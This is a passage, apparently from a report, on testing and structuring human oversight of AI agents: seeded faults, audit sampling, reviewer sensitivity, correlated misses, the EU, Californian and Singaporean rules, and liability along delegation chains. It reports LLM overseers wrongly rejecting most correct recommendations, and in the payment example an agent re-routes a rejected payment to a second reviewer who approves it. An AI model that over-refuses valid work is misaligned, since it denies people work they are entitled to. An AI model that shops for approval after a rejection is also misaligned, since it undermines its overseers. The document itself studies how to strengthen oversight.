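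The policy also needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. In one set of tests, wrong estimates raised its cost to as much as about 10 per cent above the best possible. Wang and colleagues then tried the policy with language-model agents choosing suppliers, using a script that always returned the right answer in place of the person. When the simulated person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the policy's cost was 11 per cent lower than the simpler policy's, but this result came from only ten sets of tasks and varied widely between them.

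The model also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, so it leaves out the cases that come back as extra work. Suppose the reviewer with 18 new cases an hour gets one in ten wrong, and each of those comes back for another review with the same chance of error. The total rises to 20 cases an hour, which is all the reviewer can handle, so the queue keeps growing instead of staying at a 27-minute wait.

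## Testing whether review catches errors

To set a threshold, pick a reviewer or plan a workload, a deployer needs to know how many errors the reviewer catches. The deployer can learn almost nothing about this from the approval rate, which is the easiest figure to get because the software already logs every decision.

### Why approval rates reveal little

The table below shows how three reviewers would do in the running example, where 30 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. The third reviewer pays no attention and rejects 29 proposals at random.

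| Reviewer (assumed) | Errors caught | Correct proposals overridden | Approval rate | Share of rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 27 | 2 | 97.1% | 93% |
| Unqualified | 12 | 10 | 97.8% | 55% |
| Random | 1 | 28 | 97.1% | 3% |

The qualified reviewer catches more than twice as many errors as the unqualified one, yet their approval rates differ by only 0.7 percentage points. The random reviewer has the same approval rate as the qualified one but catches almost no errors. Approval rates are a poor guide to how many errors a reviewer catches because the rate equals 1 − [pd + (1 − p)f], which counts both the errors they catch and the correct proposals they wrongly reject as non-approvals. The 93 per cent acceptance rate among Claude Code users is ambiguous for the same reason.

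If the deployer knows the agent's error rate, the approval rate can still show that errors got through, because any approvals beyond the number of correct proposals must be mistakes. The unqualified reviewer approves 978 proposals when only 970 are correct, so at least 8 errors got through (the real number is 18). In the extreme case, a person who never overrides a system with a known error rate is not reviewing it, as Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for overseeing AI in software security.

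### Measuring both kinds of mistake

A deployer can measure the catch rate by placing known errors, called seeded faults, among real cases. For example, someone copies a real payment request, changes one digit of the account number and puts the copy in the reviewer's queue. The software must block this payment whatever the reviewer decides, since some reviewers will approve it. It should also record why the reviewer objected, because a reviewer who rejects the payment over its date hasn't found the fault.

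The false override rate takes less work to measure. The qualified reviewer rejects about 29 proposals in 1,000 and the unqualified one about 22, so a second person can recheck every rejection. That person should see the rejections mixed with approved cases, without knowing which are which.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, show what can happen when a deployer measures only the catch rate. They had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's criteria. Half of the recommendations broke one criterion, and the models could always see a customer review that exposed the problem. The models caught at least 99 per cent of these errors on average, and named the right criterion 98 per cent of the time.

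However, the worst of the five models also rejected 58 per cent of the correct recommendations. This rose to 96 per cent when each recommendation came with a detailed account of how the recommender had checked its work. The model would have scored almost perfectly on a test containing only seeded faults. The two Anthropic models in the study barely changed, and labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described reduced the problem in the others. The errors were easy to see, so the study doesn't show how well the models would find hidden ones.

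### Auditing the cases nobody reviewed

Seeded faults test the reviewer but not the agent's choice of what to escalate. To test that choice, the deployer needs to audit a random sample that includes cases the agent handled alone.

An auditor who finds no errors in such cases needs to have checked about 450 of them to be reasonably sure that their error rate is below 0.7 per cent, the qualified reviewer's break-even rate. If the true rate were 0.7 per cent, an auditor would find no errors in 450 cases only about one time in 20. At $40 per case, the audit would cost $18,000.

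Sampling more heavily where errors are likely gives more information for the same money. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* illustrates this with 1,000 items, of which 20 are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so if the reviewer misses one, the measured catch rate changes by 50 percentage points. Sampling 40 items of each type avoids this, but the auditor must then weight the results by how common each type is.

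For example, suppose the agent handled 9,000 small payments and 1,000 large ones without asking. An auditor checks 200 of each and finds 1 wrong small payment and 10 wrong large ones. Pooling the samples gives an error rate of 2.75 per cent, but this is misleading because large payments make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the work. The correct estimate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%

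The separate rates are more useful than the total. An error rate of 5 per cent on large payments exceeds the break-even rate even for the unqualified reviewer who overrides 1 per cent of correct proposals, so the agent should ask a person about those payments.

### How many seeded faults are enough

A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 seeded faults has a measured catch rate of 90 per cent, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the plausible range. If m is the measured rate and n the number of faults, the 95 per cent interval is

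[m + z²/2n ± z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Seeded faults caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 142 of 200 | 71% | 64% to 77% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

Twenty faults are enough to tell the qualified reviewer from the unqualified one, but detecting a fall from 90 to 71 per cent, the loss of skill assumed earlier for a reviewer who is out of practice, takes closer to 200. At $40 each, 200 faults would cost $8,000 per reviewer. Waiting for 200 real errors instead would take about 6,700 cases, and someone would have to recheck all of them to find the errors.

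Estimating false override rates takes even larger samples because the rates are so low. If a reviewer overrides 2 of 1,000 correct proposals, the confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.7 per cent. For 10 of 1,000, it runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, so the two ranges still overlap. However, ordinary work supplies many correct proposals.

### Skill and readiness to object

A reviewer can raise their catch rate simply by objecting more often. Signal detection theory separates this from a real improvement in skill. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks, and that the reviewer objects when the impression passes a certain level. With Z converting each rate into a position on the normal curve, as before, the two quantities are

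sensitivity = Z(d) − Z(f)

decision standard = −½ [Z(d) + Z(f)]

Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer tells wrong proposals from right ones. A lower decision standard here means that the reviewer objects more readily. (In the word-theme experiment by Benk and Miller, a lower standard meant accepting more readily, because the task was to spot themes instead of errors.)

The qualified reviewer has a sensitivity of 4.16 and a standard of 0.80. The unqualified reviewer, at 2.07 and 1.29, is less skilled and more reluctant to object. If a manager told the unqualified reviewer to object more often and their sensitivity stayed at 2.07, they would have to override 21 per cent of correct proposals to catch 90 per cent of errors. In every 1,000 cases, they would override about 200 correct proposals to catch 15 more errors.

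The usual sensitivity measure may not fully separate reviewers' skill from their readiness to object. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) asked 31 airport screeners to judge X-rays both as they normally would and with a greater readiness to object. Measured sensitivity fell when they objected more readily, although their skill should have been the same. This is probably because prohibited items vary in how hard they are to find, whereas the formula assumes that bags with and without such items vary equally.

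With another 124 screeners, Sterchi and colleagues estimated that Z(d) changes only half as much as Z(f). If the same were true of the unqualified reviewer, catching 90 per cent of errors would mean overriding 77 per cent of correct proposals. The gap between 21 and 77 per cent is a good reason to measure both rates again after changing a reviewer's instructions, rather than calculate the effect.

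Testing reviewers only once, when they are appointed, is not enough, because their standard for decisions can also drift without any new instructions. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who received only a recommendation, with or without an explanation, accepted themes on weaker evidence in the second half of the experiment than in the first, while people without AI did not.

### What airports have learned

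Airports have used seeded faults for many years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener notices it. Screeners then get feedback, which they would otherwise rarely receive because real threats are so uncommon. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

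The images are also meant to keep screeners alert. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people report them less often and decide more quickly that nothing is there. In one laboratory baggage task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 per cent made people miss targets four times as often. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a test of seven remedies. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms.

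A test in which half of the cases are wrong may make reviewers more alert, so their catch rate could be lower in ordinary work, where only 3 per cent are wrong. To measure normal performance, testers should spread seeded faults thinly through ordinary work.

Riz à Porta and colleagues examined how realistic the projected images are. At one European airport, where screeners detected 88 per cent of the images, 51 screeners rated a sample of 600. They judged 34 per cent unrealistic, because the object was badly placed or because no attacker would put it there. They judged 65 per cent unrealistic when the object was added to loose items in a tray, and 8 per cent when it was added to a bag.

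Unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, so the screeners would probably find fewer than 88 per cent of real threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for baggage screeners of up to 95 per cent, though differences in airports and methods could explain much of the gap. The projected images still seem useful for comparing screeners, because screeners who detect more of them also do better in a separate certification test.

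*Aviation Security* (2016), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that nearly 14 per cent of American airports sent in no results from projected-image tests in the 2013 financial year. Some had new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the software, and others had old machines that needed staff to upload the results by hand.

The Transportation Security Administration also had people carry prohibited items through airport checkpoints. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports where local staff had been running them. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests. Officials suspected that screeners had often recognised the local tests, and officials at seven of ten airports told GAO that they struggled to find testers the screeners didn't know. The gap narrowed after headquarters discussed the results with local managers. A company that lets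 a team test its own reviewers could easily get flattering results too, because the reviewers may recognise the tests.

### When seeded faults mislead

Reviewers of agents may also recognise seeded faults, for example if fake payments always come from the same test account or arrive on a Monday. Ghanem advises keeping the faults secret and changing them regularly. Deployers can also build them from the agent's own past mistakes and ask reviewers afterwards to guess which cases were fake. If they guess much better than chance, the test needs more convincing faults.

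Seeded faults also take up time. Adding 20 to every 1,000 cases increases the work by only 2 per cent, but for the reviewer who gets 18 cases an hour, the mean wait would rise from 27 minutes to about 34. Seeded faults may also slow down decisions on other cases. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had students and other young adults search images for a target that appeared in 4 per cent of them. Either two people searched each image, or one person did, with extra images that always contained a target raising the overall share to 44 per cent.

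In the first experiment, people with the extra images took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds in the other condition. In the second, which used more realistic shapes, people with the extra images found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Neither experiment showed a convincing improvement in sensitivity, so Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. The participants were not radiologists and 44 per cent is an extremely high rate, but the results give reason to doubt that seeded faults make reviewers more skilled.

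The most serious objection is that seeded faults may differ from the agent's real errors. A person who invents faults will think of wrong amounts and missing signatures, while the agent may misread a contract in a way that nobody thought of. Ghanem proposes a ratio to check for this:

miss rate on the agent's own errors / miss rate on independently seeded faults

If a reviewer misses 10 per cent of the seeded faults but 30 per cent of the agent's own errors, the ratio of the two miss rates is 3. Ghanem treats a ratio above 1 as evidence that the agent and the reviewer share blind spots, but the seeded faults could also just have been too easy. In either case, the deployer should use a catch rate of 70 per cent in the cost rule instead of 90.

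Examples of the agent's own errors usually come from audits and complaints, so the ratio leaves out errors that nobody has found. Random audits will find some of these, but not all.

### Whether a second reviewer helps

A second reviewer catches less of what the first one missed when both find the same errors hard. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of 1,000 errors, and their misses are independent, about 10 errors get past both. Suppose instead that 900 of the errors are easy and 100 are hard, and that each reviewer independently misses 2 per cent of the easy ones and 82 per cent of the hard ones. Each reviewer still misses 100 errors in total, but about 68 get past both, and nearly all of those are hard ones.

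The general formula, which Ghanem takes from research on software reliability, is

share missed by both = (first miss rate × second miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two reviewers find the same cases difficult. Here it is 5.8 percentage points, which added to 1 per cent gives 6.8 per cent. There is evidence that both people and programs tend to fail on the same cases. Chen and Howe cite research on visual search which found that when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Ghanem describes an experiment in which 27 programs written independently from the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

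AI reviewers have the same problem. Ghanem cites a 2026 preprint in which combining five AI-written programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Using models from different companies may help less than it seems, because the companies train on much of the same public data.

A deployer can measure the overlap by giving both reviewers the same 200 seeded faults. If each misses 20 and their misses are independent, about 2 faults should get past both. If 13 or 14 do, as in the example above, the second review adds little. A different kind of check would probably help more than another similar reviewer. Software that compares every account number with the supplier register is unaffected by fatigue or a persuasive explanation from the agent, though it can't catch an error in the register itself.

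### Indicators of effective review

Ghanem sets out seven conditions that make effective review possible, with an indicator for each.

| Condition | What it requires | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task unaided and practises it | Catch rate on seeded faults without the machine's help |
| Time | The reviewer has longer than a competent person needs | Median review time against time available, and queue length |
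| Information | The request shows the evidence, its source, the machine's uncertainty and the limits on its authority | Missing fields in the decision records |
| Judgement before verdict | The reviewer records a view before seeing the recommendation | Share of decisions with such a record, and how often the two disagree |
| Vigilance | The reviewer meets seeded faults and varying reliability | Catch rate over time, and override rate against the machine's error rate |
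| Organisational independence | The reviewer is outside the team that builds or runs the system | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest |
| Power to halt | The reviewer has a tested way to stop the system in time | Time taken to stop it in drills |

Some of these indicators are stronger than others. The catch rate measures the reviewer's performance, while complete records and separate reporting lines only show that the reviewer had a fair chance of catching errors. Comparing the override rate with the agent's error rate will expose a reviewer who approves everything, but the random reviewer would pass, with an override rate of 2.9 per cent against an error rate of 3 per cent. The table also omits the false override rate and the audit of unescalated cases. Ghanem recommends error-free test cases and sampling after the fact elsewhere in the article, and a deployer should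 add both.

The article is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it remains unproven that organisations that meet all seven conditions catch more errors.

### Acting on the results

Test results can justify changes to the escalation rule, the reviewer pool or the agent's permissions, and each needs different evidence.

A rough estimate of the catch rate is often enough for the escalation rule. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 faults has a true catch rate between 70 and 97 per cent. With a false override rate of 0.2 per cent, that puts the break-even error rate between about 0.6 and 0.9 per cent. The false override rate matters more. If it could be between 0.05 and 0.7 per cent, the break-even rate ranges from 0.5 to 1.2 per cent. If an audit finds that some kind of unescalated case has an error rate above break-even, as with the large payments, the deployer should also make the agent escalate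 those cases more often.

Decisions about individual reviewers need more evidence. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 faults could be as good as one who catches 18, so removing the first reviewer on that result alone would be unfair. A reviewer with high sensitivity who rarely objects may only need feedback, or a clear statement that they are allowed to refuse. Low sensitivity calls for training, easier cases or a different reviewer. If everyone misses the same fault, the request probably obscures the evidence, and replacing the reviewers won't help.

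The deployer should also consider which faults reviewers miss. Gaube, Langer and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 faults but misses those in the two largest payments may be less useful than one who catches 15 and misses only those in small payments.

If nobody in the reviewer pool can reliably catch a serious type of error, the agent should lose permission to take actions that could involve it until another check can catch it. A failed halt drill is reason to suspend the agent's riskier actions without waiting for a larger sample.

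Whether an agent gets more freedom should depend on audits of its actual errors. Ghanem suggests that, when there are many cases, auditing a sample of limited, reversible actions would catch more errors than asking a person to approve each one. This is plausible given how people respond to constant prompts, but nobody has tested it directly. A deployer who wants to try it should start with actions that are easy to undo and keep seeding faults to see whether the audit finds them.

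## Assigning responsibility before the agent starts

Test results are only useful if somebody has the power to act on them. Before the agent handles its first case, the deployer should decide who does each job, who can stop the agent, who must explain a mistake and who pays for any damage it causes. These can be four different parties, although people often use "responsibility" for all four roles.

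### Doing, deciding, answering and paying

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent prepares a $10,000 payment, and the bank details belong to a fraudster. The company pays an outside firm to check such payments, and a bookkeeper there recommends releasing this one. The company's finance manager, who alone can release or stop payments, has set the system to release whatever the bookkeeper recommends. The chief financial officer approved this arrangement and has to explain the loss to the board. An insurer covers most of the loss.

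| Part of responsibility | Question to settle | Who has it here |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Who checks the payment? | The bookkeeper |
| Authority | Who can release or stop it? | The finance manager |
| Answering for it | Who must explain what went wrong? | The chief financial officer |
| Paying for harm | Who bears the loss? | The insurer |

The split is acceptable in itself, since companies outsource and insure work all the time. It becomes a problem if the board blames the bookkeeper, who could not stop the payment and may never have seen the supplier register. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for a system they had little control over. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding human experts to a chain of delegation merely to absorb liability.

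Insurance can also weaken the company's reason to pay for a good check. In the running example, the qualified reviewer prevents $251 of loss per case and costs $40. If the insurer bears 90 per cent of each loss, the review saves the company only about $25 per case, so the company would save money by dropping it. Keeping the reviewer makes financial sense for the company only if it bears at least 16 per cent of the loss. An insurer can correct this by requiring the review as a condition of cover. When the loss falls on customers or passers-by, nobody may be able to require the review, which is one reason to require it by law.

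### What the law requires of reviewers

Two European laws and two sets of Californian rules include provisions on who may review an automated decision. They differ in whom they cover, and some do not apply yet.

| Rule | Who must comply | What the reviewer needs | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A system they can understand, interpret, override and stop | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
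| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployers of those systems | Competence, training, authority and support | Same dates |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations that make significant decisions about people by software alone | Under official guidance, authority and competence to change the decision, and all the relevant data | Since May 2018 |
| California's privacy regulations | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of all relevant information, and authority to change the decision | In force since January 2026, with duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 |
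| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act | Health plans and insurers | A clinical licence and competence in the specific clinical issue | Since January 2025 |

The AI Act divides the work between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, sets out the supplier's part. The supplier must enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

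The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it does not define competence or specify how to test it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, which is some evidence of authority but not of competence.

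Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act places responsibility for automation bias mainly on providers, and so does too little about design and context as causes. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides whether the reviewer has one minute per case or ten. Requiring awareness of the bias is also a weak safeguard, as the trial with trained physicians in Pakistan showed.

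Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them without changing their requirements for reviewers. A high-risk system already in service on the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agent whose supplier replaces the model every few months could lose this exemption quickly if a new model counts as a significant change. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for some regulated products where other EU law protects people equally well.

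Providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate the system for them, which would include an outside bookkeeper. The Omnibus weakened this duty in July 2026, and the text now states that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

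Because the right covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, an organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice made the right harder to avoid in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

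California's privacy regulations include a similar test in their definition of automated decision-making. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions on matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. Technology falls outside the definition if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. A business using technology for these decisions must therefore either pay for reviewers who meet this test or tell people about the technology, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

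Under the Physicians Make Decisions Act, software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional competent in the specific clinical issue can make that determination. They must first consider the patient's history and circumstances and the treating clinician's recommendation. An insurer's agent must therefore escalate every proposed denial on these grounds, however high its confidence. Without the competence requirement, a dermatologist could rule on heart surgery.

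Suppose the overloaded accountant described earlier reviewed loan applications under the same conditions. Her review would not meet California's definition or the European guidance, because she could neither consider the relevant information nor change the outcome. Once the AI Act's requirement of authority applied, her employer would breach that too. A doctor working under these conditions would have the licence that the health law requires but could not properly consider the patient's history.

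None of these rules sets a minimum time per case or a minimum catch rate, so the unqualified reviewer from the running example might satisfy all of them on paper. Results from seeded faults would help a deployer prove its reviewers' competence, but they could also create new obligations. Article 26 will require a deployer to suspend a high-risk system, and inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A deployer that discovers its reviewers miss most serious errors may struggle to argue that it had no such reason.

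These rules do not cover most of the agents discussed so far. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and credit scoring, but would not normally include an agent that pays suppliers or edits code. Road vehicles have their own EU legislation, so Articles 14 and 26 would not apply directly to a robotaxi. The GDPR and Californian rules concern decisions about people. A company could therefore assign an unqualified reviewer to its purchasing agent without breaking any of these rules, unless another law covered the payment.

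### Singapore's voluntary guidance

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, part of which covers the actions that these laws leave out. It recommends limiting an agent's risks in advance, keeping people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls and helping users act responsibly. Under the framework, organisations should decide which steps need human approval, such as irreversible ones, and check regularly whether the oversight works. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, they are also expected to use software to help monitor highly autonomous agents, since no human team can read all their logs.

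The financial guidance is closer to the purchasing example. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's banks, joined financial and technology companies in publishing a white paper called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Fintech News Singapore reports that the paper covers agents that may make payments, submit trading orders or approve credit. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* says the framework defines how an institution authorises an agent's actions, when it brings in a person, and what it records at each decision. These checks take place before the agent acts.

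Neither document is legally binding. They are useful because they recommend designing oversight for each action, whereas the AI Act starts from broad categories of use. MAS also has guidelines on AI risk that call for controls in proportion to the risk. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (The Business Times), Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues that a bank should be able to state what risk each human checkpoint controls.

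Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Removing a third of the reviews could therefore cut variable costs by almost a quarter. Pan's employer sells technology to such banks, but the figure shows why managers will want fewer checkpoints. Writing down each checkpoint's purpose protects the ones worth keeping from being cut. The qualified reviewer in the running example rejects only about 3 per cent of proposals, so the review could look like a waste of money to someone who didn't know how much those rejections save.

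### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that requiring a person to oversee a system may do harm if the person can't do the job. He examines 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override the software, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches depend on people noticing and correcting an algorithm's errors, which the evidence indicates they mostly can't do.

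According to Green, such policies can make matters worse in two ways. The promise of human oversight can make a flawed or controversial algorithm look acceptable, so an agency adopts a tool it should have rejected. When the tool causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Suppose, in the running example, that a public agency would refuse to use software that gets 3 per cent of cases wrong, but agrees once the supplier promises that a person will check every decision. If that person is the unqualified reviewer, the error rate falls only to 2.8 per cent. The agency has then accepted nearly all of the errors it meant to avoid, and it can blame an employee for them.

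Green wants institutions to carry the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that case and approve or reject it before the agency could go ahead. An agency that couldn't show which errors its reviewers catch would not be able to count them as a safeguard.

The evidence on automation bias supports much of Green's case, but it does not show that oversight always fails. Radiologists in the experiments still caught many errors, and organisations can improve reviewers' screens, workloads and training. Green's objection is strongest against a rule that requires a reviewer without requiring evidence of results. Article 26(2) could become such a rule if regulators accept job descriptions as proof of competence.

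Human review can also be defended without assuming that reviewers are good at spotting errors unaided. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people should be able to challenge significant decisions that AI makes about them. A person who contests a decision usually knows something the system doesn't. If a lender's software misreads an applicant's income, the applicant can send a payslip and explain the mistake. The reviewer then has one disputed fact to check, which is much easier than searching a file for an error that may not exist.

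Dignity is another reason to involve a person. Someone refused a home or medical treatment may want a person to listen, give reasons and take their circumstances seriously, even if the answer stays the same. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list protecting dignity as a role for people in automated systems, separate from correcting errors. They want lawmakers to specify which role they intend, because different roles need different conditions.

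Dignity is a reason to offer a proper hearing to people who ask for one, with a reviewer who has the time and power to change the result. It gives little support to having an employee briefly check every case, because approving a refusal in five seconds, without reading the file, is no more respectful to the applicant than leaving the decision to software.

Appeals also can't replace a check on accuracy. Suppose software wrongly refuses 30 of 1,000 applicants and 6 of those 30 appeal. Even a perfect reviewer would leave 24 people wrongly refused. Those who don't appeal may be the ones with the least time, money or confidence. A deployer therefore needs audits or advance review to find errors, and appeals so that people can be heard. Green's criticism applies mainly to the job of finding errors and leaves the case for appeals largely intact.

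### Responsibility along a delegation chain

Responsibility for a reviewer's mistake is harder to assign when the agent that hired the reviewer was working for another agent. Suppose a landlord's agent, A, asks a maintenance company's agent, B, to deal with a faulty boiler. B pays a freelance inspector, C, to judge from photographs whether the boiler is safe to restart. C has never worked on this type of boiler and wrongly says it is safe. The restart causes $10,000 of damage.

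Tomašev and colleagues propose that each party in a chain of delegation should answer for those it engages. If A engages B and B engages C, A has no contract with C, so A claims against B, and B can then claim against C. B cannot excuse itself by blaming C, because B had to verify C's work before using it. B must also give A a signed record of C's part. A then checks both the work that B did directly and the evidence that B properly checked C.

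This gives B a good reason to choose a competent inspector. But a signed record proves only who gave an answer and that nobody has altered it since. If the assistant in the Austin case had signed the "No", the signature would have been valid. B's record should therefore include both C's answer and evidence that C was fit to judge this type of boiler, such as a licence or test results.

Long delegation chains need a further safeguard, because the person who started the job can't reasonably audit a subcontractor four steps away. Agents along the way may also pass on instructions without thinking, as long as none breaks an explicit rule. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", set points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal (the person the job is being done for) for new authority.

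The first option is hard to apply when the party accepting liability is software, because an agent cannot own assets or be sued. Its promise to cover a $10,000 loss is worth nothing unless a person or company backs it. In the boiler example, "B is liable" has to mean that the maintenance company is liable. If the landlord runs both A and B, there is no separate party to claim against. If B belongs to an anonymous operator, the landlord may have nobody to pursue. C, a freelancer paid $25 to look at some photographs, can be sued but may not have $10,000.

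As a partial answer, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the party taking on a task place money in escrow beforehand. The system treats the work as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period and deposits a matching sum. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses their deposit.

The deposit must be large enough to make skipping a review unprofitable. Suppose B's operator can save $40 by skipping a qualified review, which raises the chance of a wrong result from about 0.5 to 3 per cent. If clients discover half of all wrong results before the dispute period ends, skipping the review adds about 1.25 percentage points to the operator's chance of losing the deposit. The deposit then has to exceed about $3,200. That amount would still cover only about a third of a $10,000 loss, and none of it if the client discovered the error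 after the dispute period.

When an error is discovered late, the proposal relies on damage to the agent's reputation. That should matter to an established company, but it matters much less to an operator who can abandon one agent and launch another under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues list the mass creation of false identities among the threats to such markets. A deposit equal to the full possible loss would protect the client better but would exclude most freelance reviewers.

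A firebreak should therefore let an agent accept liability only if the software can confirm that an identifiable person or company has agreed to be bound and has enough money or insurance to pay. Otherwise the agent should have to go back to the human principal.

Going back to the landlord can also fail if the agent asks the wrong question. If it asks whether the boiler is safe, it makes the landlord the reviewer, even though the landlord knows no more than C and much less than a heating engineer. The landlord can sensibly answer a question about authority, because that choice belongs to the landlord and takes no knowledge of boilers. The agent could ask, "The maintenance company wants to rely on a freelancer without a boiler licence, and nobody will cover a mistake. Do you agree, or should it send an engineer?"

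Asking a person for approval at every link in the chain would soon bring back approval fatigue. The obvious places for a firebreak are where the work passes to another company, where an action becomes irreversible, and where the possible loss exceeds what the next party can pay. A tenant injured by the boiler would have no contract with anyone in the chain, so these arrangements would not settle the tenant's claim, which is a matter for the courts.

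### The record to keep for each escalation

Assigning responsibility depends on reconstructing what happened. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them. But these logs mostly record what the machine did. They may show that someone pressed "approve" at 10:42 without showing why that person received the case or what was on the screen.

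A useful record covers both sides of the handoff. Here is what one might contain for the accountant who received the $10,000 payment request.

| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action and reason for asking | Pay $10,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed last week. The change triggered a review. |
| Who was chosen, and by what | Accountant 14, selected by the routing software |
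| Why this person | On the approved list for supplier payments. Caught 18 of 20 seeded faults in the last test. |
| What the reviewer saw | Saved copy of the screen. It showed the agent's note that the details matched, but not the email or the supplier register. |
| How long the reviewer had | 60 cases waiting and one hour to review them. This case was open for 50 seconds. |
| What the reviewer decided, and why | Rejected. "Details changed recently and I can't check the source." |
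| What happened next | The agent sent the request to accountant 9, who approved it after 12 seconds. The payment went out. |
| Who answers for the arrangement | The chief financial officer |

Without the last few entries, an investigator might see only that accountant 9 approved a fraudulent payment. The full record shows that the first accountant objected, that neither the screen nor the timetable allowed a proper check, and that the system let the agent ask again. It protects the first accountant, identifies three faults the company can fix, and would give a regulator much better evidence about competence, authority and support than an organisational chart.

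Software other than the agent should write the record as events happen, because the agent's own summary may be wrong. The screen copy should be exact, since a database may have changed by the time anyone investigates. If one agent passes the case to another, each handoff needs its own entry. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) includes handoffs in decision–action lineage, its term for an auditable chain from the original data through the decision and action to their effects.

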